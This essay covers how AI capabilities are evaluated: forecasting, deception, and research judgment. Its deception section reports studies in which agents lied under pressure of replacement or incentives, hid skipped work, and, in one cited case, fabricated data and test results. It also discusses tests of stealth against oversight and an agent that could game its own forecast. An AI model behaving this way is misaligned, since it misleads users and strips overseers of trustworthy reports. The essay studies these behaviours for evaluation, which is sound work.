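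Even independent questions leave a lot to luck. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that a forecaster with noisy probabilities would beat a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments. The spring FutureEval results imply a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.25 points, the organisers would need

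n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (18/1.25)² ≈ 1,600

shared questions, or about 16 tournaments of the same size. By then, developers would have replaced the bots many times.

### What the skill covers

High scores on these tests don't necessarily reflect good judgment in the everyday sense. *Tetlock Among the Machines* argues that people often use judgment as a shortcut when full analysis would take too long, and that AI doesn't need to. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. *AIA Forecaster* calls search arguably the most important part of forecasting. If these papers are right, much of the recent progress may come from faster and broader research, and may not carry over to decisions where there is little to look up.

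The tests also favour questions that resolve soon and have clear answers. The Metaculus Cup, for example, covers about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told Hindustan Times that people still have an edge over periods of years, but AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test. AI progress has been unusually hard to predict. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. The post counts this among a series of underestimates, but notes that these errors may amount to one correlated failure, which would be weaker evidence of a lasting bias.

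Conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else does, are closer to what decision-makers need. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found around late 2025 that AI systems were significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. The experts it consulted a year later still thought AI was behind top superforecasters. Cassi is more confident and already sells conditional forecasts, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*.

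Even an accurate conditional forecast can give bad advice about what to do. Suppose a shop usually cuts its prices when demand is weak:

| Demand | Chance of meeting sales target without a price cut | With a price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 30% |
| Strong | 70% | 80% |

A price cut raises the shop's chance of meeting its target by 10 percentage points whether demand is weak or strong. But if 80% of cuts happen when demand is weak and 80% of decisions not to cut happen when it is strong, the shop meets its target 40% of the time after a cut and 60% of the time otherwise. A forecaster who knows only whether the shop cut its prices gets the best possible Brier score by forecasting 40% after a cut and 60% otherwise. A manager who took the difference between those forecasts as the effect of a cut would wrongly conclude that cutting prices hurts sales.

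An agent that plans its own actions needs to predict what each possible action would cause, but in the real world an evaluator sees only the result of the action the agent took. To get around this, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. They can then compare a model's causal forecasts with the effects of the change. Skill in a game may not predict skill at real decisions, however. Agents can also influence the events they forecast. An agent that predicts it will miss a deadline and then works slowly enough to miss it will get an excellent Brier score, so evaluators need to score the result of the work as well as the forecast.

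### Training on resolved questions

Once a question has an answer, developers can use it for training. They give the model the question and information from before the event. The model outputs a probability q and receives a reward such as 1 − (q − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This reward is one minus the Brier score, so the model gets the highest reward on average by reporting its actual estimate of the probability.

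The reward is noisy. For an event with a true probability of 80%, a forecast of 80% earns 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.84. A forecast of 100% earns 1 or 0, for an average of 0.80. The difference of 0.04 is small compared with the effect of luck on any one reward, so training needs many questions.

Companies are already training models to forecast. *AI Is Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that Lightning Rod trained a model on 100,000 past questions, and quotes the company's chief executive, Ben Turtel, as saying that predicting the future is "inherently verifiable". Torchcast, whose three submissions led ForecastBench's early dataset leaderboard in July 2026, combines models it trained itself with commercial ones. Neither example shows how much the training helped. To measure that, a developer would have to test the same model on new questions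 before and after training, with the same search tools both times. Leaks are a danger in training too, because a model that can find or remember the answers will get high rewards without learning to forecast.

In Greenblatt's terms, training on past questions makes short-range forecasting developer-checkable, though not self-checkable. Long-range forecasting is much harder to make developer-checkable, because any twenty-year question that has already resolved dates from 2006 or earlier, and a current model's training data covers what happened since. Forecasting scores could therefore rise quickly on questions that resolve within months, while models improve little at predicting the next decade or the effects of their own actions.

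## Measuring the ability to deceive

Capability is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. A model that seldom deceives may still be good at it. Suppose a skilled model tries to deceive on 2% of occasions and succeeds in 90% of its attempts, while a clumsy one tries on 60% of occasions and succeeds in 3% of its attempts. Both deceive someone on 1.8% of occasions. But if new training or instructions made both models try every time, the skilled one would succeed on 90% of occasions and the clumsy one on 3%.

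Propensity can change a great deal while capability stays much the same. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B played a game in which it could keep a danger secret from the other players, and it deceived them in 86% of runs. The researchers then pushed the model's internal activations toward their average during honest answers, and at the strongest setting the rate fell to 0%. They found no evidence that this impaired the model's play, though they couldn't rule out some loss of ability. The 0% is evidence of what the adjusted model tends to do, but only weak evidence of what it could do.

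### Telling deception from error

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of misleading AI output, defines deception broadly as output that systematically causes or maintains false beliefs. This includes invented citations and other errors that are side effects of training, which the paper calls behavioral deception. Calling deception strategic requires evidence that the model has an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and chooses its output for that reason. The tests below are meant to measure this narrower kind, which differs from error, though few can establish all three conditions.

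An evaluator often can't tell from the output alone whether a false claim is deceptive. Shi and colleagues give the example of a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information, may be agreeing with the user because training rewarded agreement, or may be trying to keep the user engaged. An evaluator can investigate by checking that the model has the correct information and then varying whether the false claim would help it reach a goal. If the model makes the claim mainly when it would help, error is a poor explanation.

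Deception also doesn't require a false statement. The taxonomy distinguishes fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion (misleading someone with true statements through framing or emphasis). All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed test fabrication, but only nine test omission and three touch on pragmatic distortion. A model that misled people without stating anything false would look honest on most of these benchmarks.

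### DecepEval

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, measure propensity by varying the model's reasons to deceive. They wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks set in 28 professional scenarios, such as clinical trials and financial compliance. Both versions of a task contain the same facts, tools and budget. One is neutral, and the other adds one of four inducements:

- Pressure, such as a warning that a missed deadline could lead to the agent's replacement.
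- Incentive, such as a reward or a better ranking.
- Opportunity, such as a system that trusts the agent's report without checking it.
- Conflict, such as a department that wants an earlier conclusion preserved despite new evidence.

The agent receives the relevant facts, so the judge, Claude Fable 5, can compare them with the agent's report. If a tool's output shows that a file doesn't exist and the agent claims to have downloaded it, the judge marks the attempt as deceptive. In a sample of 100 attempts, the judge agreed with the combined judgment of human annotators 97% of the time.

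The table gives deception rates for five of the nine models, with the neutral rate followed by the induced rate.

| Model | Reporting on tool use | Coding | Long workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2% → 36.8% | 1.6% → 31.7% | 1.5% → 47.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.5% → 45.5% | 11.1% → 27.3% | 5.5% → 84.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% → 36.0% | 20.4% → 64.4% | 58.3% → 83.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% → 54.8% | 4.9% → 40.1% | 3.1% → 99.6% |
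| GLM 5.3-Flash | 4.9% → 27.1% | 2.2% → 10.7% | 33.1% → 94.0% |

Inducements raised the deception rate for every model in every kind of task, by 41.6 percentage points on average. On tool-use tasks, incentives produced the most deception in eight of the nine models. The increases are better evidence of strategic deception than the neutral rates. An agent that loses track of a fact during a long workflow may report something false by mistake, but it should do so about equally often with or without an inducement. Forgetfulness could therefore explain some of Claude Opus 5's 58% neutral rate, but it is unlikely to explain the rise to 83%.

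Induced deception was lowest in software engineering, at 37%, compared with over 70% in medicine, law and finance. Xu and colleagues suggest that models make fewer false claims in software engineering because tests of the code would expose them. If so, models will look more honest when measured on checkable work than they are elsewhere. But the software tasks differed from the others in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of checkability.

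The researchers also compared deception with the models' scores on outside benchmarks of similar work. On tool-use tasks, more capable models generally deceived less when induced. In coding, they showed a weak tendency to deceive more. In long workflows, so many rates were close to 100% that a relationship would be hard to see. The comparison covered only nine models, so it supports only loose conclusions, and models with similar skills sometimes behaved very differently. GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar scores on the benchmark for long workflows, but their induced deception rates were 94% and 48%.

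"Capability" in that comparison means skill at the work, not skill at deceiving. DecepEval doesn't measure how well an agent deceives, because the manager or client it would deceive exists only in the scenario. Nobody has to believe the agent's report, so an obvious lie counts as much as a convincing one.

### Deceiving other agents without instructions to

Casey and colleagues also measure propensity, but in their game an agent may deceive other AI agents that can reply. Four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one deadly. An agent scores 2 points for having a food room to itself, 1 for sharing it with one other agent and 0 for sharing it with more. It loses a point in the deadly room. Only one agent knows which room is deadly. That agent could get the top score honestly by warning the others and agreeing with them on who takes which room.

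Each of eight models played the informed agent 49 times against the same mixture of opponents. The informed agent was deceptive in 73% of the 392 runs, and the rate for individual models ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models weren't less deceptive. The definition of deception is broad and includes staying silent. Only one run was categorized as making false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge. In nearly all the other deceptive runs, the agent proposed the deadly room to someone, kept quiet, or endorsed a plan that sent another player there.

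The two benchmarks rank some models in opposite order. GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 90% of its runs in this game and Terra in 6%, but in DecepEval's long workflows with inducements, Sol deceived much less often than Terra. Part of the difference may come from how the benchmarks define deception, but a model's propensity to deceive also seems to depend heavily on the situation. A ranking from one test therefore doesn't reliably predict behaviour in another.

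### Social-deduction games

Testing the ability to deceive requires a model that is trying to deceive and someone who is trying not to be fooled, and social-deduction games supply both. In Mafia, also called Werewolf, a hidden minority kills other players by night, and by day everyone discusses who the killers are and votes to remove a suspect. In the video game Among Us, the hidden players are impostors among a crew with tasks to finish. The hidden role requires deception, so these games show little about how often a model would deceive of its own accord. The players being deceived are usually other models.

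Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, ran 2,054 games of a text version with 18 models, each game with five crew members and two impostors. They gave every model one Elo rating as an impostor, called Deception Elo, and another as a crew member, called Detection Elo. After each game, an impostor's rating R changes to

R + 32(S − E), where E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_c − R)/400)).

S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, R_c is the crew's average rating, and E is the impostor's expected chance of winning. An impostor rated 200 points above the crew has an E of 76%, so it gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a loss.

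Reasoning models of the time, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were much better impostors than the other models but only about as good at detecting impostors. *WOLF*, a Werewolf benchmark by Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, similarly describes models as convincing deceivers but weak detectors. In *Among Us*, however, impostors can win without fooling anyone if the crew is slow, because they also win when the game reaches 50 steps.

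*Game Arena* (2026) improves on ordinary ratings, which mix a model's skill with the built-in advantages of the roles it happens to receive, by reporting a separate contribution for each role in Werewolf. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview ranked highest, with positive contributions both as werewolves and as villagers. The stronger deception and weaker detection that researchers saw in 2025 may therefore not apply to all newer models, though the games and ratings are too different for a direct comparison.

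*Lies We Can See* (2026) points out that results also depend on the prompts and software around the model, as they do in the business simulations, so a poor result doesn't prove that the model is a poor deceiver.

A player's role also does not show which of its statements are lies. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 5,404 public statements from 150 Chinese-language Werewolf games, notes that a werewolf may state facts and a villager may be mistaken. The werewolves used more emotionally intense language, but almost all of the difference came from one word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". A detector that learned this habit would recognise how werewolves talk, whether or not they were lying.

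### A better liar or a weaker judge

A deceiver's win rate depends on who is trying to catch it. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, made this dependence explicit with a reduced form of Mafia. Three players remain: a mafioso, a detective who knows the mafioso's identity, and a villager who has to decide which of them to believe. The researchers model the mafioso's chance of winning, p, as

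ln(p/(1 − p)) = v × (m − d),

where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is how sensitive the villager is to the difference. Suppose m is 0 and d is 0.6. The mafioso wins 23% of games if v is 2 but 43% if v is 0.5, although its own skill is the same.

Costa and Vicente fitted the formula to 14,000 games between ten models. Its squared error on combinations left out of the fit was 77% lower than that of always predicting 50%. The models varied widely in how well they detected the mafioso. Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so only 50.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. A mafioso would therefore have looked far more skilled against only Claude Sonnet 4 than against Grok 3 Mini.

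Under this formula, a higher v helps the mafioso if the mafioso is more convincing than the detective. So v measures how strongly the villager responds to the better performance, which is not quite the ability to find the truth. Like PieArena's ratings, m is relative. The researchers set its average to zero, so it can't show an improvement shared by all ten models.

Comparing results over time requires old and new models to play each other. Suppose liars won 40% of games against detectors in 2025, and a new generation of liars won 55% against a new generation of detectors in 2026. Either of these explanations would fit:

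| Players | Liars' win rate if the liars improved | Liars' win rate if the detectors got worse |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 liars, 2025 detectors | 40% | 40% |
| 2026 liars, 2025 detectors | 55% | 40% |
| 2025 liars, 2026 detectors | 40% | 55% |
| 2026 liars, 2026 detectors | 55% | 55% |

Only the games between generations can separate the explanations. *SocialGym* (2026) also reports how well the villagers detect werewolves. GPT-5-mini voted for a living werewolf 77% of the time, compared with 39% by chance, and GPT-4o-mini did so 67% of the time, compared with 42%. These figures help, but they depend on how good the werewolves were, so a high rate could reflect either skilled villagers or weak werewolves.

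A fixed panel of detectors gives a more stable measure. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) used a single detector, GPT-4-Turbo, to read transcripts of 35 Mafia games between GPT-4o agents and 28 games between people. GPT-4-Turbo identified at least one of the two mafia players in 52.3% of its readings of the AI games and 58.6% of its readings of the human games. The paper concludes that the AI players deceived better than the human players.

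The evidence for that is weak. Guessing would have succeeded slightly more often in the human games, and subtracting chance reduces the difference from 6.4 points to 3.8. Even if every reading were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points. The AI transcripts were also much longer, averaging about 29,500 words per game, compared with 430 for the human ones. The detector may have had trouble finding evidence in so much text, however well or badly the players lied.

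A single fixed detector also has its own weaknesses. Cui and colleagues gave five LLM judges the same 480 statements, half of them by werewolves, and the judges identified the speaker's side correctly between 60.8% and 70.2% of the time. The choice of judge alone therefore changed the measured accuracy by more than nine percentage points. Using several judges makes the average less dependent on any one of them, but if new models could always fool the panel, it would no longer distinguish good liars from excellent ones.

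People are the most relevant detectors when people would be the ones deceived. Most deception games set AI against AI. *RogueAI* (2026) has a person question two models in free conversation, but it doesn't aim to measure capability. To measure it, an evaluator could ask new volunteers each year to judge a mix of recent transcripts and ones saved from older models. If volunteers began catching the old models more often, people would have become better detectors. If they caught the old models as often as before but the new ones less often, the models would have become better liars. The evaluator would need about 385 independent judgments of each set of transcripts to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%. This test is incomplete, though, because volunteers can't question the models.

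The mixture should include honest speakers as well, because otherwise a detector could get a perfect score by accusing everyone. Misplaced suspicion can also do harm. In Casey and colleagues' game, 237 agents received an honest warning, and 44% of those that voiced doubts about it entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of the others. A fairer score is the percentage of liars a detector catches minus the percentage of honest speakers it accuses. A detector that catches 80% of liars but accuses 50% of honest speakers scores 30, while one that catches 60% and accuses 10% scores 50.

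Detectors can also examine a model's internal activations. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained a simple classifier on activations from the open-weight model Phi-4, using examples from outside the game. It separated deceptive from other behaviour almost perfectly, but the deception labels closely matched the impostor role, so the classifier may partly have been detecting the role. A high score also doesn't show whether a person would have believed the model.

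### Testing the abilities that deception requires

Another approach is to test separate abilities that serious deception would need. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), uses five tests of stealth, the ability to reason about and get around oversight, and eleven of situational awareness, the ability to reason about oneself, one's surroundings and one's deployment. The tests measure capability, and the parties to be deceived are the people and systems overseeing the model. The researchers found no concerning level of either ability in the frontier models of the time.

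This approach is better at ruling out a danger than at confirming one. If a harmful plan needs both stealth and awareness, and a model shows adequate stealth on 5% of attempts and adequate awareness on 60%, the plan can succeed on at most 5% of attempts. That conclusion holds only if both abilities are necessary, the tests are no harder than real situations, and the model isn't underperforming on purpose. High scores on both would be less conclusive, because a model might have each ability and still fail to combine them.

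The 2025 result doesn't apply to later models. METR's *Progress Report* suggests that stealth was still a relative weakness in June 2026, but agents may still have been good enough at it to cause harm. Tests of this kind are also scarce. Of the benchmarks Shi and colleagues surveyed, 76% concern deceiving users, 16% deceiving evaluators and 6% deceiving developers or the training process.

### The dispute over staged scenarios

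Evaluators disagree about how much to conclude when a model deceives in a situation they designed to tempt it. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso object that most deception tests either use text the model didn't produce or force it into a situation or persona and make it lie under pressure. On this view, the tests prompt the behaviour they measure. An agent that keeps a wrong conclusion because its department demanded it may be showing obedience more than a tendency to deceive.

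The case for staged tests is that they can warn of harm before it happens, and that deadlines, rewards and weak checks are common in real work. Similar behaviour has appeared with less staging. Casey and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Smyth and others in which agents asked to review a set of files skipped some in most runs, then usually hid the gap or falsely claimed to have reviewed every file. Xu and colleagues cite a user's 2025 report that an agent on the coding platform Replit had fabricated data and test results to hide its failures.

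DecepEval's results count against the simplest form of the objection. When Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 one inducement, an incentive, it deceived in 58.7% of cases and refused in 24.2%. With all four inducements at once, it deceived in 19.3% and refused in 57.0%. The model may have deceived less because it recognised the manipulation. A crudely staged test can therefore make a model look more honest than it would be under subtler pressure. The experiment covered only one model and added the inducements in a fixed order.

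A test can encourage deception without explicitly asking for it. Casey and colleagues told every agent to maximise its score and told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret, so withholding it was a sensible way to play. They acknowledge that a model may care less about the consequences in a game than in real use. When they added that the deadly room was permanently fatal, only Claude Opus 5's deception rate changed much, falling from 100% to 76%. When they told all the players that one of them knew which room was deadly, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 90% to 0%. Such large changes make it risky to treat any one of these rates as a model's general level of dishonesty.

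A staged test can show that certain conditions lead a model to deceive, but estimating how often it would deceive in real use also requires knowing how common those conditions are. GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 2.2% of DecepEval's tool-use tasks without inducements and 36.8% with them. If 10% of real tasks contained similar inducements and the model behaved the same way, it would deceive in 0.1 × 36.8% + 0.9 × 2.2% = 5.7% of tasks. If half did, it would deceive in 19.5%. Xu and colleagues don't estimate the share of real tasks that contain such inducements, which would have to come from records of real use.

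## Measuring research judgment

Research judgment combines several skills, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. Suppose a laboratory wants its language model to make fewer arithmetic mistakes. Someone has to decide whether the problem deserves a month of work, guess which remedy is most promising, design an experiment to test it, divide the budget between remedies, and interpret the results.

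| Part of judgment | Available measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Expert ratings, or comparison with what researchers went on to publish | Good questions that nobody has taken up |
| Predicting which experiment will work | Forecasts of results the model can't have seen | Whether the experiment was worth running |
| Designing the experiment | Expert review of a completed study | Alternatives the reviewer didn't think of |
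| Allocating effort | Progress per dollar, compared with people | Work without a single number to improve |
| Reading the result | Comparison of the model's claims with a repeat run or an expert's reading | Mistakes the expert shares |

Evaluators can test a model's choice of question and its predictions in isolation, but design, allocation and interpretation mostly appear together, when the model carries out a whole project.

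### Choosing a question

In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues had AI agents search a collection of papers that ended in 2025 and write research proposals in four areas of computer science. The team then checked how well the proposals matched papers published in the same areas in 2026.

To compare ideas, a language model reduces every proposal and paper to five items: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each 2026 paper, a search finds the five most similar proposals, and an LLM judge decides which items the paper shares with any of them. Rarer matches count for more, because each item's weight is −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that match a similar human paper on that item. If half of the papers match on an item, its weight is 1, and if 1 in 32 match, its weight is 5. Scoring the human papers against each other gives the human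 level, which was 13.6% in machine-learning systems.

Across more than 90,000 proposals from six models, the agents averaged 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on choice of literature. They matched researchers' problems and motivations much more often than researchers' approaches and plans.

The human level is a demanding comparison, because researchers writing papers in 2026 could read each other's new work and the agents couldn't. The six models also include small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the averages are a poor guide to how the best models perform. Scores also don't rise reliably with general ability. On ideas in machine-learning systems, when agents could see each other's proposals, Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, scored 5.95%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from July 2026, scored 2.32%. Llama's proposals were more varied than Gemini's, which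 helps to cover more human papers, but variety alone doesn't explain the gap, because Haiku's proposals were even more varied and scored 2.30%.

Matching other researchers' ideas is also different from having good ones, since an unmatched proposal could be an opportunity that everyone else missed. Zhong and colleagues tested this by asking experts to rate the proposals without knowing where they came from. The experts rated the unmatched proposals lowest, which suggests that most were weaker ideas.

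Another approach is to have a model choose between research directions. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) gives the model a project's context and two plausible next directions, then records which it picks. The paper uses these choices to describe the model's preferences, which it distinguishes from forecasting which direction would succeed. Measuring skill would require pursuing both directions and comparing the results.

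### Ideas before and after execution

Expert ratings of written ideas can be misleading. In studies by Si and others, experts judged research ideas from people and from models. According to Zhong and colleagues, the models' ideas had an advantage at first, but it narrowed once researchers had carried out the ideas. The early ratings are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were older and the advantage didn't last.

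Ratings may drop after execution because models write proposals that sound better than the ideas are, or because the evaluator picked ideas whose initial ratings were high by luck. If people's and models' ideas are equally good, but experts' ratings of the models' ideas contain more random error, luck will have raised the ratings of the top model ideas more, and those ratings will fall further after execution. An evaluator can avoid this problem by carrying out a random sample of ideas from each source instead of the top-rated ones.

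The expert review in *IdeaTaste* suggests that newer models still have a similar weakness. Experts rated their proposals below the 2026 papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. But the human ideas came from research that had already been completed and published, whereas the models' ideas had not been filtered in this way. A fairer comparison would include human proposals that researchers later abandoned.

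### Predicting which experiment will work

Predictions about experiments are easier to score than choices of research question, because experiments produce definite results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave a model two research ideas, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safeguards, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They collected 6,000 pairs from conference papers for training and 1,585 for testing. All the test pairs were published after the base model's training data ended. On unpublished ideas, some of them generated by an AI agent, the system was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

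A laboratory that could test only one idea from each of 100 such pairs would pick the better one about 64 times, rather than the 50 expected by chance. The unpublished ideas are the more useful test because many failed ideas never reach a conference. A model trained on published pairs could learn to rank successful ideas without learning to recognise ideas that fail.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the same task to 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards. The researchers train small models, with 8 billion parameters, on these pairs. Since a leaderboard shows which idea won, a developer can reward correct predictions automatically. This part of research judgment is therefore becoming checkable, at least for ideas that aim to raise a benchmark score. Training on this task might not improve how well a model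 chooses research questions.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models and experts predict the outcomes of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. All the experiments came from studies published after March 2025, to keep the results out of the models' training data. Each task describes the experimental setup and the planned measurements, and the answer is a multiple-choice selection, a number or a written prediction. The 15 models, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, got between 14% and 26% right, and a separate group of experts got about 20%.

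The experts and the models also rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

Suppose an expert and a model each predict the outcomes of 100 experiments and call 20 of those outcomes predictable. The expert gets 16 of those 20 right and 4 of the other 80. The model gets only 4 of its 20 right, and 16 of the other 80. Evaluators who report only accuracy would call the two equal, since each got 20 right. But a laboratory could skip some experiments on the expert's advice, while the model's advice would be nearly useless for that purpose.

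Models also had trouble identifying useful background information. Information chosen by experts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, but information the models generated themselves often lowered it.

Tests like this are expensive and go out of date. SciPredict cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of expert time, or about $830 and 18 hours per task. More recent training data may include the answers, so tracking progress requires a steady supply of new experiments.

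### Whole projects on unpublished questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested design, allocation and interpretation together using what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to review the agent's attempt. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question. The researchers preferred this to anonymous conference review, which is noisy and lets a developer submit many AI-written papers and publicise only the acceptances.

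The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The research question from one was whether a language model's personality can be broken into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The question from the other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tables of data, such as TabPFN, has become less accurate on new data. Neither question included hints about a solution.

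Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for language-model use, a separate budget for experiments, and full access to a computer and the web. It could delegate work to other agents and request AI reviews. People fixed a software fault, extended the original five-day deadline by a day, and asked for clearer writing.

The authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy detector |
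|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |

The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments and checks. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early approaches, and both authors found a few minor results interesting. In a survey before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, which didn't happen. The group's median estimate of the chance of at least a "weak accept" was 30%.

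The experimental design was much weaker. The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then dropped the ideas when the results were poor. In the detector project, the agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours. It then argued that no detector using the model's internal workings could do better than ordinary methods. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The failure of a few signals doesn't show that every other signal would fail, and the agent had plenty of time to look for more.

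The agents also allocated their effort poorly. The agent on the personality project planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent, although they could check the balance at any time and their own reviews still recommended rejection.

The AI reviews identified many of the faults that the authors later raised, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They didn't abandon a failing approach and start again, even though they could have given the question to a new agent with no record of the earlier attempts.

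Kirgis and colleagues see a possible gap between recognising good research and producing it. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good papers from bad ones, developers could use their judgments as a reward in training. But both papers reviewed here were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A simple way to test whether the reviewers can tell the difference would be to give them a mix of strong and weak papers written by humans.

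### How far the two rejections go

Opus 4.8 might have failed because of OpenClaw, the software that ran it. To check this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. GPT-5.6 Sol used real data that had changed over time, which was an improvement, but its experiments were still too small and it made no new contribution. It also spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. Spending too little and spending too much are both failures of allocation, but a measure that counts only unused budget would detect only the first.

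Two questions are a tiny sample, and both needed original ideas, while much useful AI research is more routine. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred solutions and were co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They published the reviews and much of the agents' work so others can check their interpretation. The papers' faults were severe enough that a modest bias probably didn't change the verdicts, though it could have affected which faults the team emphasised.

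The bigger gap is the lack of a human baseline under the same conditions. The original researchers worked for months and used far more computing power. A skilled researcher with six days and the agent's budget might also have written a paper that deserved rejection. The unused budgets suggest that time wasn't the main obstacle for the agents, but they don't show what a person would have achieved. Asking a few researchers from outside each project to attempt the same question in six days would provide that baseline.

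The evaluation also doesn't test how well the agents choose a research question, because the authors supplied the question. The instructions required a paper, so the agents couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing, as a sensible researcher might have done.

### Progress per dollar

Allocation is easier to measure when the goal is a single number. In July, METR (2026) proposed comparing agents with people using the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

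If g(x) is an agent's percentage improvement after spending x dollars, and people need c dollars for each 1%, the horizon is the budget at which

g(x) = x/c.

This assumes that agents start well but run out of ideas sooner than people do. METR compares such an agent to an apple picker who can reach only the low branches. It picks quickly at first, but running it again mostly sends it back to the same bare branches. If agents kept improving at least as cheaply as people at every budget, the curves would never cross and there would be no horizon.

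METR's example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. To estimate c, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who reported spending about 140 hours on six records that together gave a 9.8% improvement. That is about 14 hours per 1%. An LLM judge estimated 10 hours per 1% from the code and discussions. METR multiplied that by 1.58, to about 16 hours, because the judge had underestimated the work on the six records. At $150 an hour, a 1% improvement costs about $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

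Six models then tried to improve a record of 85.56 seconds from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for language-model use and experiments. When METR reran their solutions to separate real gains from random variation, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8's $3,300 horizon corresponds to an improvement of 3,300/2,500 = 1.3%, or about 1.1 seconds.

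The horizon depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the human cost tenfold makes Opus 4.8's horizon 120 times longer, and at the lowest cost the two models' ranking reverses. The true cost may well be above $2,500, because METR's estimate leaves out about 500 hours of general thinking and conversation that one contributor reported. Spread over his 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the average of about 24 hours per record that the pair reported. METR also left out contributors' computing costs while including the agents', but this omission matters less because the pair spent only $3,000–4,000 each across all their records.

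The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes made by the two best models and estimated that about 70% of the ideas were good enough to merge, but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", meaning they adjusted settings more than they changed the design. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of them different combinations of a few settings. Some changes were too closely fitted to the contest's exact target to be useful elsewhere.

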